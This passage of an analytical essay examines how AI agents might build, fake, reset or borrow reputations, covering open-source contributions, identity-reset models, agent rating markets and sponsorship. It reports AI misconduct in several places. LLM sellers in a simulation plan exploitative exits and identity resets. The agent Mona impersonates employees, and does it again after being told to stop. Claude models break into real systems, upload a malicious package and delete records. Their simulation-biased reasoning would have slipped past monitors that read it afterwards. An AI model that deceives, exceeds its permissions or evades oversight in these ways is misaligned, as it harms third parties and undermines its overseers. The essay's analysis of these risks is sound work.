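This limits how quickly an AI can form one relationship, but not how many it can form at once. If an AI were trying to supply 1,000 firms, each firm's purchasing manager could get to know a different copy of it over the same ten weeks. A human salesperson working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 55 years to spend 100 hours with each manager. Personal relationships would therefore slow an AI much less than they would slow a human competitor, as long as the AI had plenty of potential partners.

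The delay is much longer when many newcomers want the same few partners. Suppose a chip manufacturer has 20 senior people who can each give 300 hours a year to new customers, and each customer needs 100 hours. The manufacturer can take on 60 new customers a year. If 600 AI-run firms apply at once, the last of them will wait ten years, however fast its AI thinks. In practice the manufacturer would probably choose the applicants with the best reputations or the most cash and ignore the others.

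The purchasing manager could delegate the work to her own AI. If it could do 90 of the 100 hours' work in an afternoon, she would finish in about one week instead of ten. If it could do 99, she would need only an hour. Two AI systems could compare stock records, test each other's ordering software and rehearse a thousand late deliveries overnight. They could also store what they learned and pass it on, so a firm would lose much less when a manager retired. If the information they shared was true, two such systems could exchange in a day some of what the Kenyan rose growers and their buyers needed hundreds of shipments to learn.

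The manager would have to trust her own AI first. That may be easier than trusting the supplier's, because she can watch it work every day and compare its advice with what happens. But her AI should run on a different model from the supplier's, for the same reason that a copy of an AI contractor is bad at checking the contractor's work. If she checks everything her AI does, she will save little of the time she hoped to save.

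Dealings delegated to AI might also lack personal attachment. Two AI systems may learn to work together well without either doing the other a favour in a bad year, unless their owners tell them to. The firms would then have to write some of the help that the dress manufacturers got from their friends into a contract.

Some firms may decide to keep the process slow. Many countries give customers a few days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman, because people who have just heard a sales pitch often regret what they agreed to. A bank worried about persuasive AI could make its staff wait a month between hearing a proposal and deciding on it, though it would lose some good borrowers to banks that decided the same day.

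## AI agents that build records in days, and what those records are worth

A business partner has limited time to get to know a newcomer, but a newcomer can build a track record without taking much of any one person's time. An AI agent working day and night could finish more jobs in two weeks than most people finish in a year, then show the results to its next customer. In February 2026, one agent did roughly this in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Outsiders can propose changes to open-source projects through *pull requests*, which each project's maintainers decide whether to merge.

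### Two weeks and two years

An AI agent called Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks of creating its account. It then looked for more work by emailing Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent described itself as autonomous and mentioned its "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", an open-source AI agent. Socket, the security company where Lawson is a developer, warned that agents able to open so many pull requests could enable later attacks on important software.

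A human attacker had already used a good record in this way. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The attacker, known only as Jia Tan, had made useful contributions for more than two years and had become a maintainer who could publish new versions. Other accounts with little history had pressed the original maintainer to accept more help. The Linux Foundation's list of warning signs of a takeover includes endorsements from unknown accounts and friendly but persistent requests from newcomers to become maintainers.

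Kai Gritun's record of several merged pull requests is decent evidence that the agent can write working code. Merging a pull request takes little trust, because a maintainer can read and test it first. But an attacker would also submit sound code at first, as Jia Tan did, so the record is weak evidence of what the agent would do with the power to publish new versions.

An AI that wrote patches faster might not have gained control of xz-utils any sooner, because the original maintainer also had to become willing to share control. But Jia Tan spent two years on one project, and an AI attacker could spend the same two years on 1,000 projects at once.

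### How maintainers responded

Maintainers were already short of time when AI-written submissions began to arrive in large numbers. The project behind cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, paid people who reported security flaws. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, only 5% of the reports in 2025 identified real flaws. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, began asking people to disclose their use of AI, but this didn't help. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, none describing a real vulnerability, and he ended the six-year-old payment scheme.

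Other projects restricted code as well as reports. In August 2025, the terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. By late January 2026, it accepted AI-written code only from maintainers or for issues they had already agreed to fix. InfoQ (2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every pull request from outside contributors. The web browser Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026, according to Shigeoka's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026), though *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not have been the only reason.

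GitHub, the website that hosts many of these projects, made such restrictions easier. In 2026 it introduced settings that let a project switch off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, as *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes. It later added limits on outsiders, and projects can exempt contributors they trust.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from software projects and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI use in code contributions, while 14.9% forbid it. But a ban on fully autonomous agents was among the most common defences against poor submissions. Some maintainers who accept code that a person wrote with AI's help would therefore evidently reject contributions from an agent such as Kai Gritun.

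In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to newcomers in 294 widely used projects. They fitted a statistical model to activity in 2023 and 2024 and used it to predict 2025. People who contributed to a project only once opened 5.8% more pull requests than predicted, and maintainers merged an 18.2% smaller share of them, a drop of about nine percentage points from roughly half. For people who contributed more than once, the share merged was only 3.5% smaller than predicted.

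Extra bad submissions alone can't explain the whole drop. If maintainers had rejected all of the additional 5.8% and treated the rest as before, the merged share would have fallen by only 5.5%. Either poor AI-written submissions also replaced better human ones, or maintainers turned down work from strangers that they would once have accepted. The study has no data on who used AI, so it can't separate these explanations. Other changes in 2025 may also have contributed.

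Some maintainers reject submissions without assessing them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-quality AI output. The maintainers had closed most of these without comment or review, and a few only because the code looked AI-made. An agent that writes good code may therefore never get the chance to show it.

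Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they would be likely to adopt. Of these, 71% would close suspicious submissions unread, and 67% would make contributors show they understand their own code. To decide which submissions need a closer look, 58% would use warning signs such as a new account or a burst of activity. Only 39% would require a verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement, which takes much more effort to run.

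### Why a cheap record counts for less

*You can contribute if you* (2026) attributes the problem to maintainers' attention, which is now the scarce resource because AI makes contributions easier to produce but not easier to review.

Making records easier to build can also make them weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose half of newcomers are trustworthy, and that before AI, 60% of the trustworthy ones and 5% of the others had ten merged pull requests, because ten took months of unpaid work that few cheats would do. By Bayes' rule, a newcomer with ten was 92% likely to be trustworthy. If AI lets 95% of the trustworthy newcomers and 90% of the others reach ten, that probability falls to 51%.

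The ease of building a record matters here only because cheats benefit from it too. If unreliable agents still failed 5% of their deals, 90 clean deals in a row would be just as informative after AI made each deal easier, provided observers knew about the failures. An agent that opens 1,000 pull requests and succeeds with 1% of them can list ten successes, and a customer who sees only the list can't tell that agent from one that succeeded ten times out of eleven.

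Observers can respond by asking for something that is still scarce. GitHub (2026) has considered letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request, which would give maintainers a chance to discuss a change before reading any code. Maintainers can also consider account age, which an AI can't speed up, but relying on it can delay work that they could check in an hour. Age is also a weak defence against attackers who plan ahead, since they can open 1,000 accounts today and wait a year to use them.

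Even an outside agent with a good record has little to offer maintainers who no longer need contributions from newcomers. Latent Space describes projects, including tldraw, that refuse outside code, partly because AI usually writes it, and have their own agents write the changes instead.

Maintainers may still consider AI-written or AI-assisted work if it comes from someone they know. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security firm assigned dozens of engineers to work with maintainers, using AI models from OpenAI. In the first week, they opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Kai Gritun opened more pull requests in two weeks, but an established firm was accountable for each of these.

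### Starting again under a new name

The threat of losing a good record does less to keep an agent honest if the agent can abandon a name with a bad record and start again under a new one (an *identity reset*). For software, getting a new name may take almost no money or effort.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If members treated newcomers and veterans alike, a cheat could return under a new name and lose nothing. Established members can prevent this by treating newcomers poorly until they have a good record. Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that,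 if members occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation.

Dues have to be large, but a newcomer that makes deals often can pay them quickly. Suppose cheating once brings in $1,000, and a newcomer earns $50 less on each deal than a veteran. After 20 deals, the newcomer has given up as much as it could gain by cheating. A supplier that does one deal a week needs almost five months to pay these dues, while an AI that does 20 a day needs one day. The honest seller in Shapiro's model pays the same kind of dues when it loses $40,000 on its first batch.

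Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which would let members trust newcomers immediately but exclude honest people who couldn't afford it. Another proposal was a free name that each person could obtain only once. To use this for AI, somebody would first have to decide whether 1,000 copies of a model should get one name or 1,000.

The ability to rebuild a record quickly makes the existing record less useful as a safeguard. At 10% interest, a party that could never trade again after a theft has reason to resist stealing anything worth less than about ten years' profit. Now suppose it can pay K for a new identity and win back all its old business after T years. Stealing a sum S then costs it only K and the profits of those T years, so with an annual profit of π and an interest rate of r, honesty pays only if

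S ≤ K + π(1 − e^(−rT))/r.

If new identities are free, the limit is about 3.9 years' profit when rebuilding a record takes five years, and two weeks' profit when it takes two weeks. Customers therefore have little reason to believe that the risk of losing their trust will restrain an AI that can earn it in two weeks.

### When a better reputation means more to steal

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a fuller model of an AI agent that can abandon its name. The model describes the agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level*, F, measures how well customers rate the agent, and the *maturity*, M, measures how much evidence supports the rating. After each round, the level becomes (1 − λ)F + λs, where s is the latest rating and λ is the weight that new ratings carry. As the agent does more business, its maturity grows by a similar rule.

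In the researchers' calculations, an agent attracts a share √(F × M) of its maximum possible business, where F is its ratings score and M is its maturity. An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets 10% of that maximum, and it needs a maturity of 0.25 to get half. Excellent ratings alone therefore can't make up for a newcomer's short record.

Each round, the agent either works honestly or cashes in. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cashes in, it takes a large part of the money customers have entrusted to it, pays a reset cost, and starts again with almost no reputation.

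In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, an agent earns a fee of 6% of the money it handles and can steal 70%. An agent with a full reputation that handles $100,000 a round can therefore earn $6,000 honestly or steal $70,000. As before, δ is the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round away. If δ is 0.95, earning $6,000 every round is worth $120,000, so the agent does better by staying honest. If δ is 0.9, the same income is worth only $60,000, so it does better by stealing. Gatta and colleagues note that δ is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so a busy agent may have more reason to be patient.

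A better reputation brings in more fees, but it also puts more money within the agent's reach. In the simplest case, where one round barely changes a reputation, the temptation to steal grows with reputation whenever

θ > f/(1 − δ),

where θ is the share the agent can steal and f is its fee. The baseline agent meets this condition when δ is 0.9. If its reset cost is $5,000, it stays honest while it handles less than about $45,000 a round and steals once it handles more. Its customers would see the same pattern as in bust-out fraud.

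Raising the reset cost raises this threshold. At $10,000, the agent stays honest until it handles about $95,000, and at roughly $10,500 it stays honest even when handling the full $100,000. Wiping the agent's record after a theft also helps, because cheating is more attractive to an agent that can keep part of its old reputation. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that AI sellers have more reason to avoid overcharging when their identity credibly persists.

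Customers can also require a *stake*, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. With a reset cost of $5,000, a stake of about $8,000 would keep the agent honest at $100,000. If tying up money costs 3% a round, the stake costs the agent about $240 of its $6,000 fee, which makes honest business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues found that a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder, and may make it work less hard. They recommend setting the stake just high enough to prevent theft.

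### Ratings that cost less than six cents

Markets already exist for AI agents with replaceable names. *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for public registers of agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). It provides separate registers for agents' identities, ratings, and independent checks of their work. Each agent gets a lasting entry that identifies its controller only by a blockchain address, which may not lead to a person or company that a customer could sue.

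The registers have run on Ethereum since January 2026, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, and by October blockchain markets held more than 550,000 agent identities. Many of the ratings may be fake. *AgentValve* cites a study of three blockchains by Xiong and colleagues, which flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns because their accounts were first funded from a shared source. More than 98% of ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's score above 90, and submitting one cost between about a quarter of a cent and six cents, whereas Kai Gritun had to write code that a maintainer would accept.

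In *AgentValve*, Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage that fake identities can do. Each agent sets a limit on how much it will risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits links the buyer to the seller with enough room left for the payment. If honest agents have extended only two links of $10 each to a group of crooks, they can have at most $20 at risk to the group at once, even if the group creates 10,000 more identities. A newcomer that wants to sell has no links, so it buys its first one from a participant that the system has trusted from the start.

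*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead of reviews. Its data cover 66 million payments by AI agents over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent. A buyer sees a good rating for a seller if the seller's other customers also pay sellers that the buyer already uses. A fraudster can invent customers, but those customers have to spend real money at honest businesses before their payments count. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, the fraudster had to spend 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

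This protection suits tiny payments. The average buyer in the data spent about $37, and 20% of that is about $7.50, so a fraudster who could then steal $1,000 would still make a large profit. Honest newcomers face a different problem. A seller with no link to a buyer's existing suppliers gets no rating from that buyer until it attracts customers who already pay those suppliers.

### Sellers that plan their exit

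*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI sellers would respond to a rating system. GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, played every buyer and seller in a simulated market. Sellers who described their items honestly made $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one, while passing off a low-quality item as high-quality made $6. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, and their ratings became visible after a delay.

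Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. On average, 63% intended to return under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared. These figures describe intentions, and asking a language model about a trick may itself suggest the trick. But people do similar things. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

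In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller that had lied lost the deposit, which turned its $6 gain into a $2 loss. Fake sales fell from about 46 per run (13% of all sales) to 14 (3%). Sellers' profits rose by about a third because buyers bought more. The sellers also produced more high-quality goods from the first round, before any of them had a rating.

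The deposits didn't always work. In a simulated price war, sellers made about eight fake sales per run with deposits and ten without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sellers that could message each other made fewer than ten fake sales per run even without deposits, so cheating depended heavily on the set-up. Each condition had only five runs.

### Paying instead of waiting

Fees and deposits can nearly remove the wait to earn trust for small services whose quality a buyer can check at once. Because a bad answer would lose a buyer only one cent, a newcomer selling one-cent answers to other agents could pay for its first link in the morning and have thousands of customers by evening.

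For larger deals, the payment has to grow with the possible theft. A non-refundable fee deters cheating only because a cheat must pay it again to come back, so a $10,000 fee won't stop an agent from taking $1 million. A $1 million deposit would, but an agent without a rich owner would first have to earn the money.

Suppose such an agent starts with $10,000, may handle only as much of its customers' money as it has on deposit, and earns the 6% fee from Gatta and colleagues' baseline. If it adds every fee to its deposit, it can handle $200 million after 170 rounds. That takes less than six months if customers can check the work and release the deposit within a day, and about 14 years if they need a month. Both times would be shorter if customers came to trust the agent and accepted smaller deposits.

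Money also doesn't help when access isn't for sale. An open-source project can't safely auction the power to publish its software, because the highest bidder might be another attacker like Jia Tan. A maintainer who doesn't want to wait two years for help may have to rely on the word of someone she already trusts.

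## Borrowing a reputation that already exists

A maintainer who accepts help on a colleague's word relies on a *borrowed reputation*, the trust a newcomer gets because an established party vouches for them. Premise 4 assumes that an AI cannot get trust this way, though human newcomers often do. A graduate gets a first job through a professor's letter, and a landlord lets a flat to a student whose parents guarantee the rent.

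In the invented case, the bank might well lend the $200 million this month if an established manufacturer guaranteed the loan. But the manufacturer would then have to worry about how the AI would behave once it had the money. If the manufacturer saw a 5% chance of a default with nothing to recover, its expected loss would be $10 million, and it would charge more than that for the guarantee. Moving the risk from the bank to the manufacturer helps only if the manufacturer knows the AI better, has more control over it, or can more easily afford the loss.

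A guarantee is a form of security because the guarantor puts up money. An established party can also help a newcomer with little more than its own reputation.

| How the newcomer borrows | What it gets | What it costs | Who loses if the newcomer cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | An established party's good opinion | A fee or a share of the business | Anyone who relied on the endorsement, and the endorser's own reputation |
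| Shared brand | The standards people expect of a familiar name | Royalties and inspections | Its customers, and everyone else who uses the name |
| Buying a name or a firm | The record itself, and often the customers | The purchase price | Customers who didn't notice the sale |
| Acting as someone's agent | Use of that party's standing for particular tasks | Supervision, and most of the credit for good work | The party it acts for |

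### What a well-known partner is worth

*Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999), by Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, is a study of young biotechnology firms. Investors could hardly judge whether such a firm's science would ever produce a drug, so the researchers expected them to look at who was willing to work with it. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* reports that among the 301 firms in the sample, those with prominent partners performed better than comparable firms without them. The researchers measured performance mainly by how soon a firm sold shares to the public and how highly the market then valued it.

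Partners mattered most to the firms investors knew least about. Invitron went public before it was three years old, with Monsanto as a shareholder, and the researchers' model predicted that this connection would raise its market value by 91%. Cytogen went public at six years old, with American Cyanamid as a shareholder, and the predicted gain was less than 1%. Nobody can observe what either firm would have been worth without its partner, but the predictions suggest that a partner's reputation can substitute for a track record, and matters little once the firm has its own. A new AI would have little track record, as Invitron did, so an established partner could help it in the same way.

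Prominent partners also help in practical ways, such as guiding a drug through regulation, and they may choose firms that would have succeeded anyway. For an investor, careful choice makes an endorsement informative. Suppose half of newcomers are reliable, and a sponsor backs 80% of the reliable ones and 5% of the others. A newcomer with its backing is then 94% likely to be reliable. In the Kenyan rose example, a newcomer would need about 54 clean deals to earn that much confidence. If the sponsor is careless and also backs 40% of the unreliable newcomers, its backing raises the probability only to 67%, the same as 14 clean deals would.

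*What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) compares competing offers to the same start-ups to measure what founders pay for a reputable backer. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture capital firm with a high reputation, and those firms bought their shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. Knowledge at Wharton describes a company that turned down a higher offer for one valuing it at $12.5 million. The investor it chose had done 33 previous deals in the company's field, and the higher bidder had done nine.

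Suppose a start-up wants to raise $5 million. A little-known investor who values it at $20 million before the new money comes in would get 20% of the company. A famous investor who values it 12% lower, at $17.6 million, would get about 22%. The founders would give up about 2% more of their company in exchange for the famous investor's reputation, advice and contacts. If an AI-run business could borrow a reputation on similar terms, it would give up little compared with what it would lose by waiting five years.

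One endorsement can also bring others. Stuart and his colleagues found that firms with well-known shareholders were more likely to attract prominent partners and prestigious investment banks. A newcomer might therefore need to persuade only one respected party, but later endorsers may rely on earlier ones instead of checking the newcomer themselves.

### Famous names at Theranos and FTX

Chicago Booth cites the biotechnology firm Gilead Sciences as a young company that attracted attention because of its board, which included a former US secretary of defense and a former secretary of state. Gilead later became one of the world's largest drug companies. The former secretary of state, George Shultz, joined the board of the blood-testing company Theranos in 2011 and introduced its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to several future directors, including Henry Kissinger.

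By 2014, investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion, but its machines could not reliably do most of the tests it sold. Few of the directors knew much about blood testing, and several had joined the board through Shultz, so their support was little better evidence that the company was sound than his alone. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX rose faster. It opened in 2019, and in January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. Its investors included Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, and Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore. FTX collapsed that November, owing customers about $8 billion it didn't have. Sequoia wrote off about $214 million and Temasek $275 million.

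FTX is good evidence against premise 4, since customers entrusted billions of dollars to a company less than three years old. Its backers had money at risk, which gave them a reason to check the company, but they could lose only a small fraction of what the customers could. An endorser's stake is reassuring only if it is large enough to make careful checking worth the expense.

### Buying somebody else's good name

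A newcomer with money can try to buy a reputation outright. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market where a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. He found that good names always have buyers in such a market.

Suppose 95% of owners who earned a good name themselves are reliable, but only half of those who bought one are. If a fifth of good names have changed hands, and customers can't tell which, they will be 86% confident in the owner of any good name. A newcomer who buys one therefore starts with 86% confidence from customers, instead of the 50% it would get under its own name. If customers noticed every sale, they would be only 50% confident in the buyer, so the name would be worth nothing to the buyer.

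Tadelis also proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names, because customers would then pay more to deal with anyone who had bought one, and bad sellers would want the names too. An AI could use this market by quietly buying small firms with long records. But this method would work less well as more AI systems used it. If newcomers came to own four-fifths of good names, customers' confidence in a good name would fall to 59%.

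A buyer may not always need to hide a change of ownership. In a model by Hakenes and Peitz (2004), customers see that a firm has a new owner and still believe, correctly, that the owner is good. A buyer who planned to disappoint the customers would soon lose them, so it has a reason to bid less for the firm than a good buyer would.

The chance to sell a name might also keep an owner honest when it is about to leave the market and has no future customers to lose. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so a departing owner would have something to protect. But Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve what buyers received, and could make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that high-quality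 sellers were more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retired, but that this trade could lower what their reputations earned them before retirement.

Someone who buys a whole firm gets its staff, licences and supplier accounts as well as its name. Large lenders and landlords are hard to fool, since many loan agreements and commercial leases require their consent before control of the firm changes. A purchased reputation would work better on small customers who never ask who owns the firm.

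### A stranger's credit card

American credit cards offer an easier way to use someone else's record. An *authorised user* may spend on another person's card account without being legally liable for the bill. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None Is Due?* that the account can still count in the user's credit history. A federal regulation requires lenders that look at credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share in this way. Card issuers generally don't report which users are spouses, so the companies that build credit scores can't tell whether an authorised user is the account holder's spouse or a stranger.

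Parents have long added their children to their credit cards to give them a credit history. Other people began paying to join strangers' accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) noted that piggybacking may help people get loans they would not otherwise have qualified for. According to Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, fraudsters also add invented identities to established accounts so that they don't have to spend years building a history.

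A parent who adds a child to a credit card has to pay whatever the child spends, and usually knows the child well. A cardholder who sells a stranger a place on the card collects a fee, and if the stranger later defaults on a car loan, the car lender bears the loss. The child's and the stranger's credit histories look alike, but only the parent's decision to add the child is good evidence about the borrower.

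Scoring companies responded by ignoring or discounting these accounts. insideARM reports that VantageScore had always left them out, and quotes the argument that using someone else's card doesn't show that a person can pay. FICO moved to close the loophole in 2007, according to the University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007). The move also threatened genuine users, many of them wives who had relied on a husband's account. Microblink says many scoring models now use a narrower test, discounting an account when the user and the owner share no address or surname.

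A borrowed record can also hurt the person who borrows it. RISMedia describes a woman who always paid her own credit card on time. When an account on which she was only an authorised user fell 30 days behind, the interest rate on her card rose from 9.9% to 23.99%.

### AI at work under a client's name

An AI model can take part in important deals through an organization that people already trust, without their having to trust the model itself. Suppose an 80-year-old law firm uses a model to draft a contract for the sale of a factory. The buyer and seller rely on the firm, which has insurance, a licence it could lose and a partner who signs the work. The model could help with hundreds of such sales in its first week. A bank could also use a new model to assess loans on the day of the model's release, and borrowers would see only the bank's name on the offer.

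Borrowing a reputation is the clearest exception to premise 4, because the model needs only the law firm's or the bank's permission, not a reputation with the buyer, the seller or the borrower. Either can grant it in small amounts, for example by letting the model draft contracts but not send them, or approve loans of up to $10,000.

When a model works under a firm's name, any good record that results belongs mostly to the firm. If the model handles 500 sales without a mistake, clients have more reason to return to the firm, but few of them will know which model it used. The firm will know, and the model's developer may too. Either could vouch for the model later, so the model can start building its own record while it relies on the firm's reputation.

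Customers may try a new model on its first day because they trust the company that made it, although a good record with one version is imperfect evidence about the next. The company's name works like a hotel chain's. Suppose one of a chain's 100 hotels saves $50,000 a year by cleaning less and loses only $20,000 of its own business as a result. That hotel gains $30,000, but if each of the other 99 loses $2,000 because guests now expect dirty rooms, the chain as a whole is $168,000 worse off. The chain therefore has to inspect its hotels. A developer has the same reason to test each model before release, since one that misbehaves can put customers off all the others.

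### Whose name was on the lease

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco shows how much a company can risk by putting its name behind an agent. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, and at about $7,500 a month the rent comes to about $270,000. By late April 2026, Luna, the agent running the shop, had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it, according to Good Morning America. The landlord could demand the rent from Andon Labs however badly the shop did.

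Andon Labs was also the formal employer of the staff at its café in Stockholm, as it was in San Francisco. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities, but because Andon Labs was the employer, the inspection was partly a test of the company. The café's agent, Mona, could do more on its own where nobody asked for a person's identity. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Mona got its outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, Sweden's widely used electronic identification. The police sent back the first application, which included a sketch Mona had made of the street without ever seeing it.

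Mona also used people's names without permission. PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department posing as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. After the company told it to stop, Mona did it again under another employee's name. An official who acted on those emails would have been trusting a real person who knew nothing about them.

Working with Andon Labs, Anthropic kept tighter control of a shop that its model Claude ran in the company's San Francisco office. The instructions for the first phase, reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, told Claude that it was the owner. But *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Claude could not make payments itself, so a human had to be involved in every purchase. When it tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, a member of staff pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone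 and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

Another employee stopped the AI shopkeeper from agreeing to a future price for a large quantity of onions, which would have broken a 1958 law. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, had been ready to go ahead. The human employees were a better check on the shopkeeper than this agent, which ran on the same underlying model and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

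### A company of its own

Forming a company for an AI can be much quicker than earning trust for it. Meow, which sells business accounts, advertises in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that an agent can have a company, a bank account and a card within 15 minutes. But the process includes an identity check and a question about who ultimately owns the company. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports a developer's claim that an agent called Manfred registered its own company without help. Even if that is true, the company began with no credit history, so a bank would have had as much reason to refuse it a large loan as to refuse any other new firm.

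Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, may go further. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez propose a type of company that an AI agent would manage day to day. It could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A person or firm would have to keep it adequately funded, but would not normally be liable for its debts. Both writers are sponsors of the plan. Nay runs the company leading its development, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

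The proposal would give an AI a name under which it could build a record, but would lend it very little reputation. Each company would have to tell the parties it deals with that it is part of a test, that the state doesn't endorse it, and when the test will end. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend them. The programme would end after 30 months, so no company in it could show a bank that it had taken out and repaid a five-year loan. A company could still complete many smaller deals in that time, and the activity log it would have to keep would make its record easier to check.

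### What a lender of reputation has to lose

A party that lends its name usually screens the newcomer first, limits what it can do, and withdraws support if it misbehaves. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how screening can fail and what the lender then has to do. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

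In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

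Anthropic misplaced its trust when it ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released products and relied on the partner's set-up. The victims had not misplaced theirs, since none of them had agreed to deal with Claude. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, though Anthropic doubts how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

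The blame fell largely on Anthropic, although the partner had built the tests. Anthropic notified the victims, searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases, and gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. A customer who relies on a developer's word about a model depends on what the developer knows, which in this case changed within two months.

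Anthropic responded by adding monitoring, isolating its test systems better, and setting requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A bank or law firm would probably also tighten its terms after a serious mistake by a model it used, and might start by reducing what the model could do on its own.

### When the lender has little control

Borrowing a reputation can remove years of waiting, but the AI then needs the lender's consent and can move only at the lender's pace. If a law firm insists that a partner spend half an hour checking each contract, one partner can approve 16 in an eight-hour day. An AI that drafts 1,000 contracts a day would need more than 60 partners. If the firm checks only a sample, the AI can work much faster, but the firm's name is then weaker evidence that any particular contract is sound.

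Requiring a sponsor's consent is a weaker limit when there are many possible sponsors. Suppose an unreliable AI asks 50 firms to sponsor it, and each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing by mistake. The chance that at least one agrees is 92%, and it is likely to be one of the less careful firms. Sponsors could protect themselves by sharing their refusals, as lenders share records of missed payments. Customers could also ask how carefully a sponsor checks, instead of how famous it is.

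A lender may also come to depend on the AI too much to withdraw its name. A law firm that has replaced most of its junior lawyers with one model can't easily suspend the model halfway through 200 cases. It could keep a second model ready, or enough staff to finish the urgent work, but both cost money that a competitor might not spend.

A lender also can't control behaviour that it doesn't notice. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. A bank that supervised its AI mainly by reading the AI's explanations could make the same mistake.

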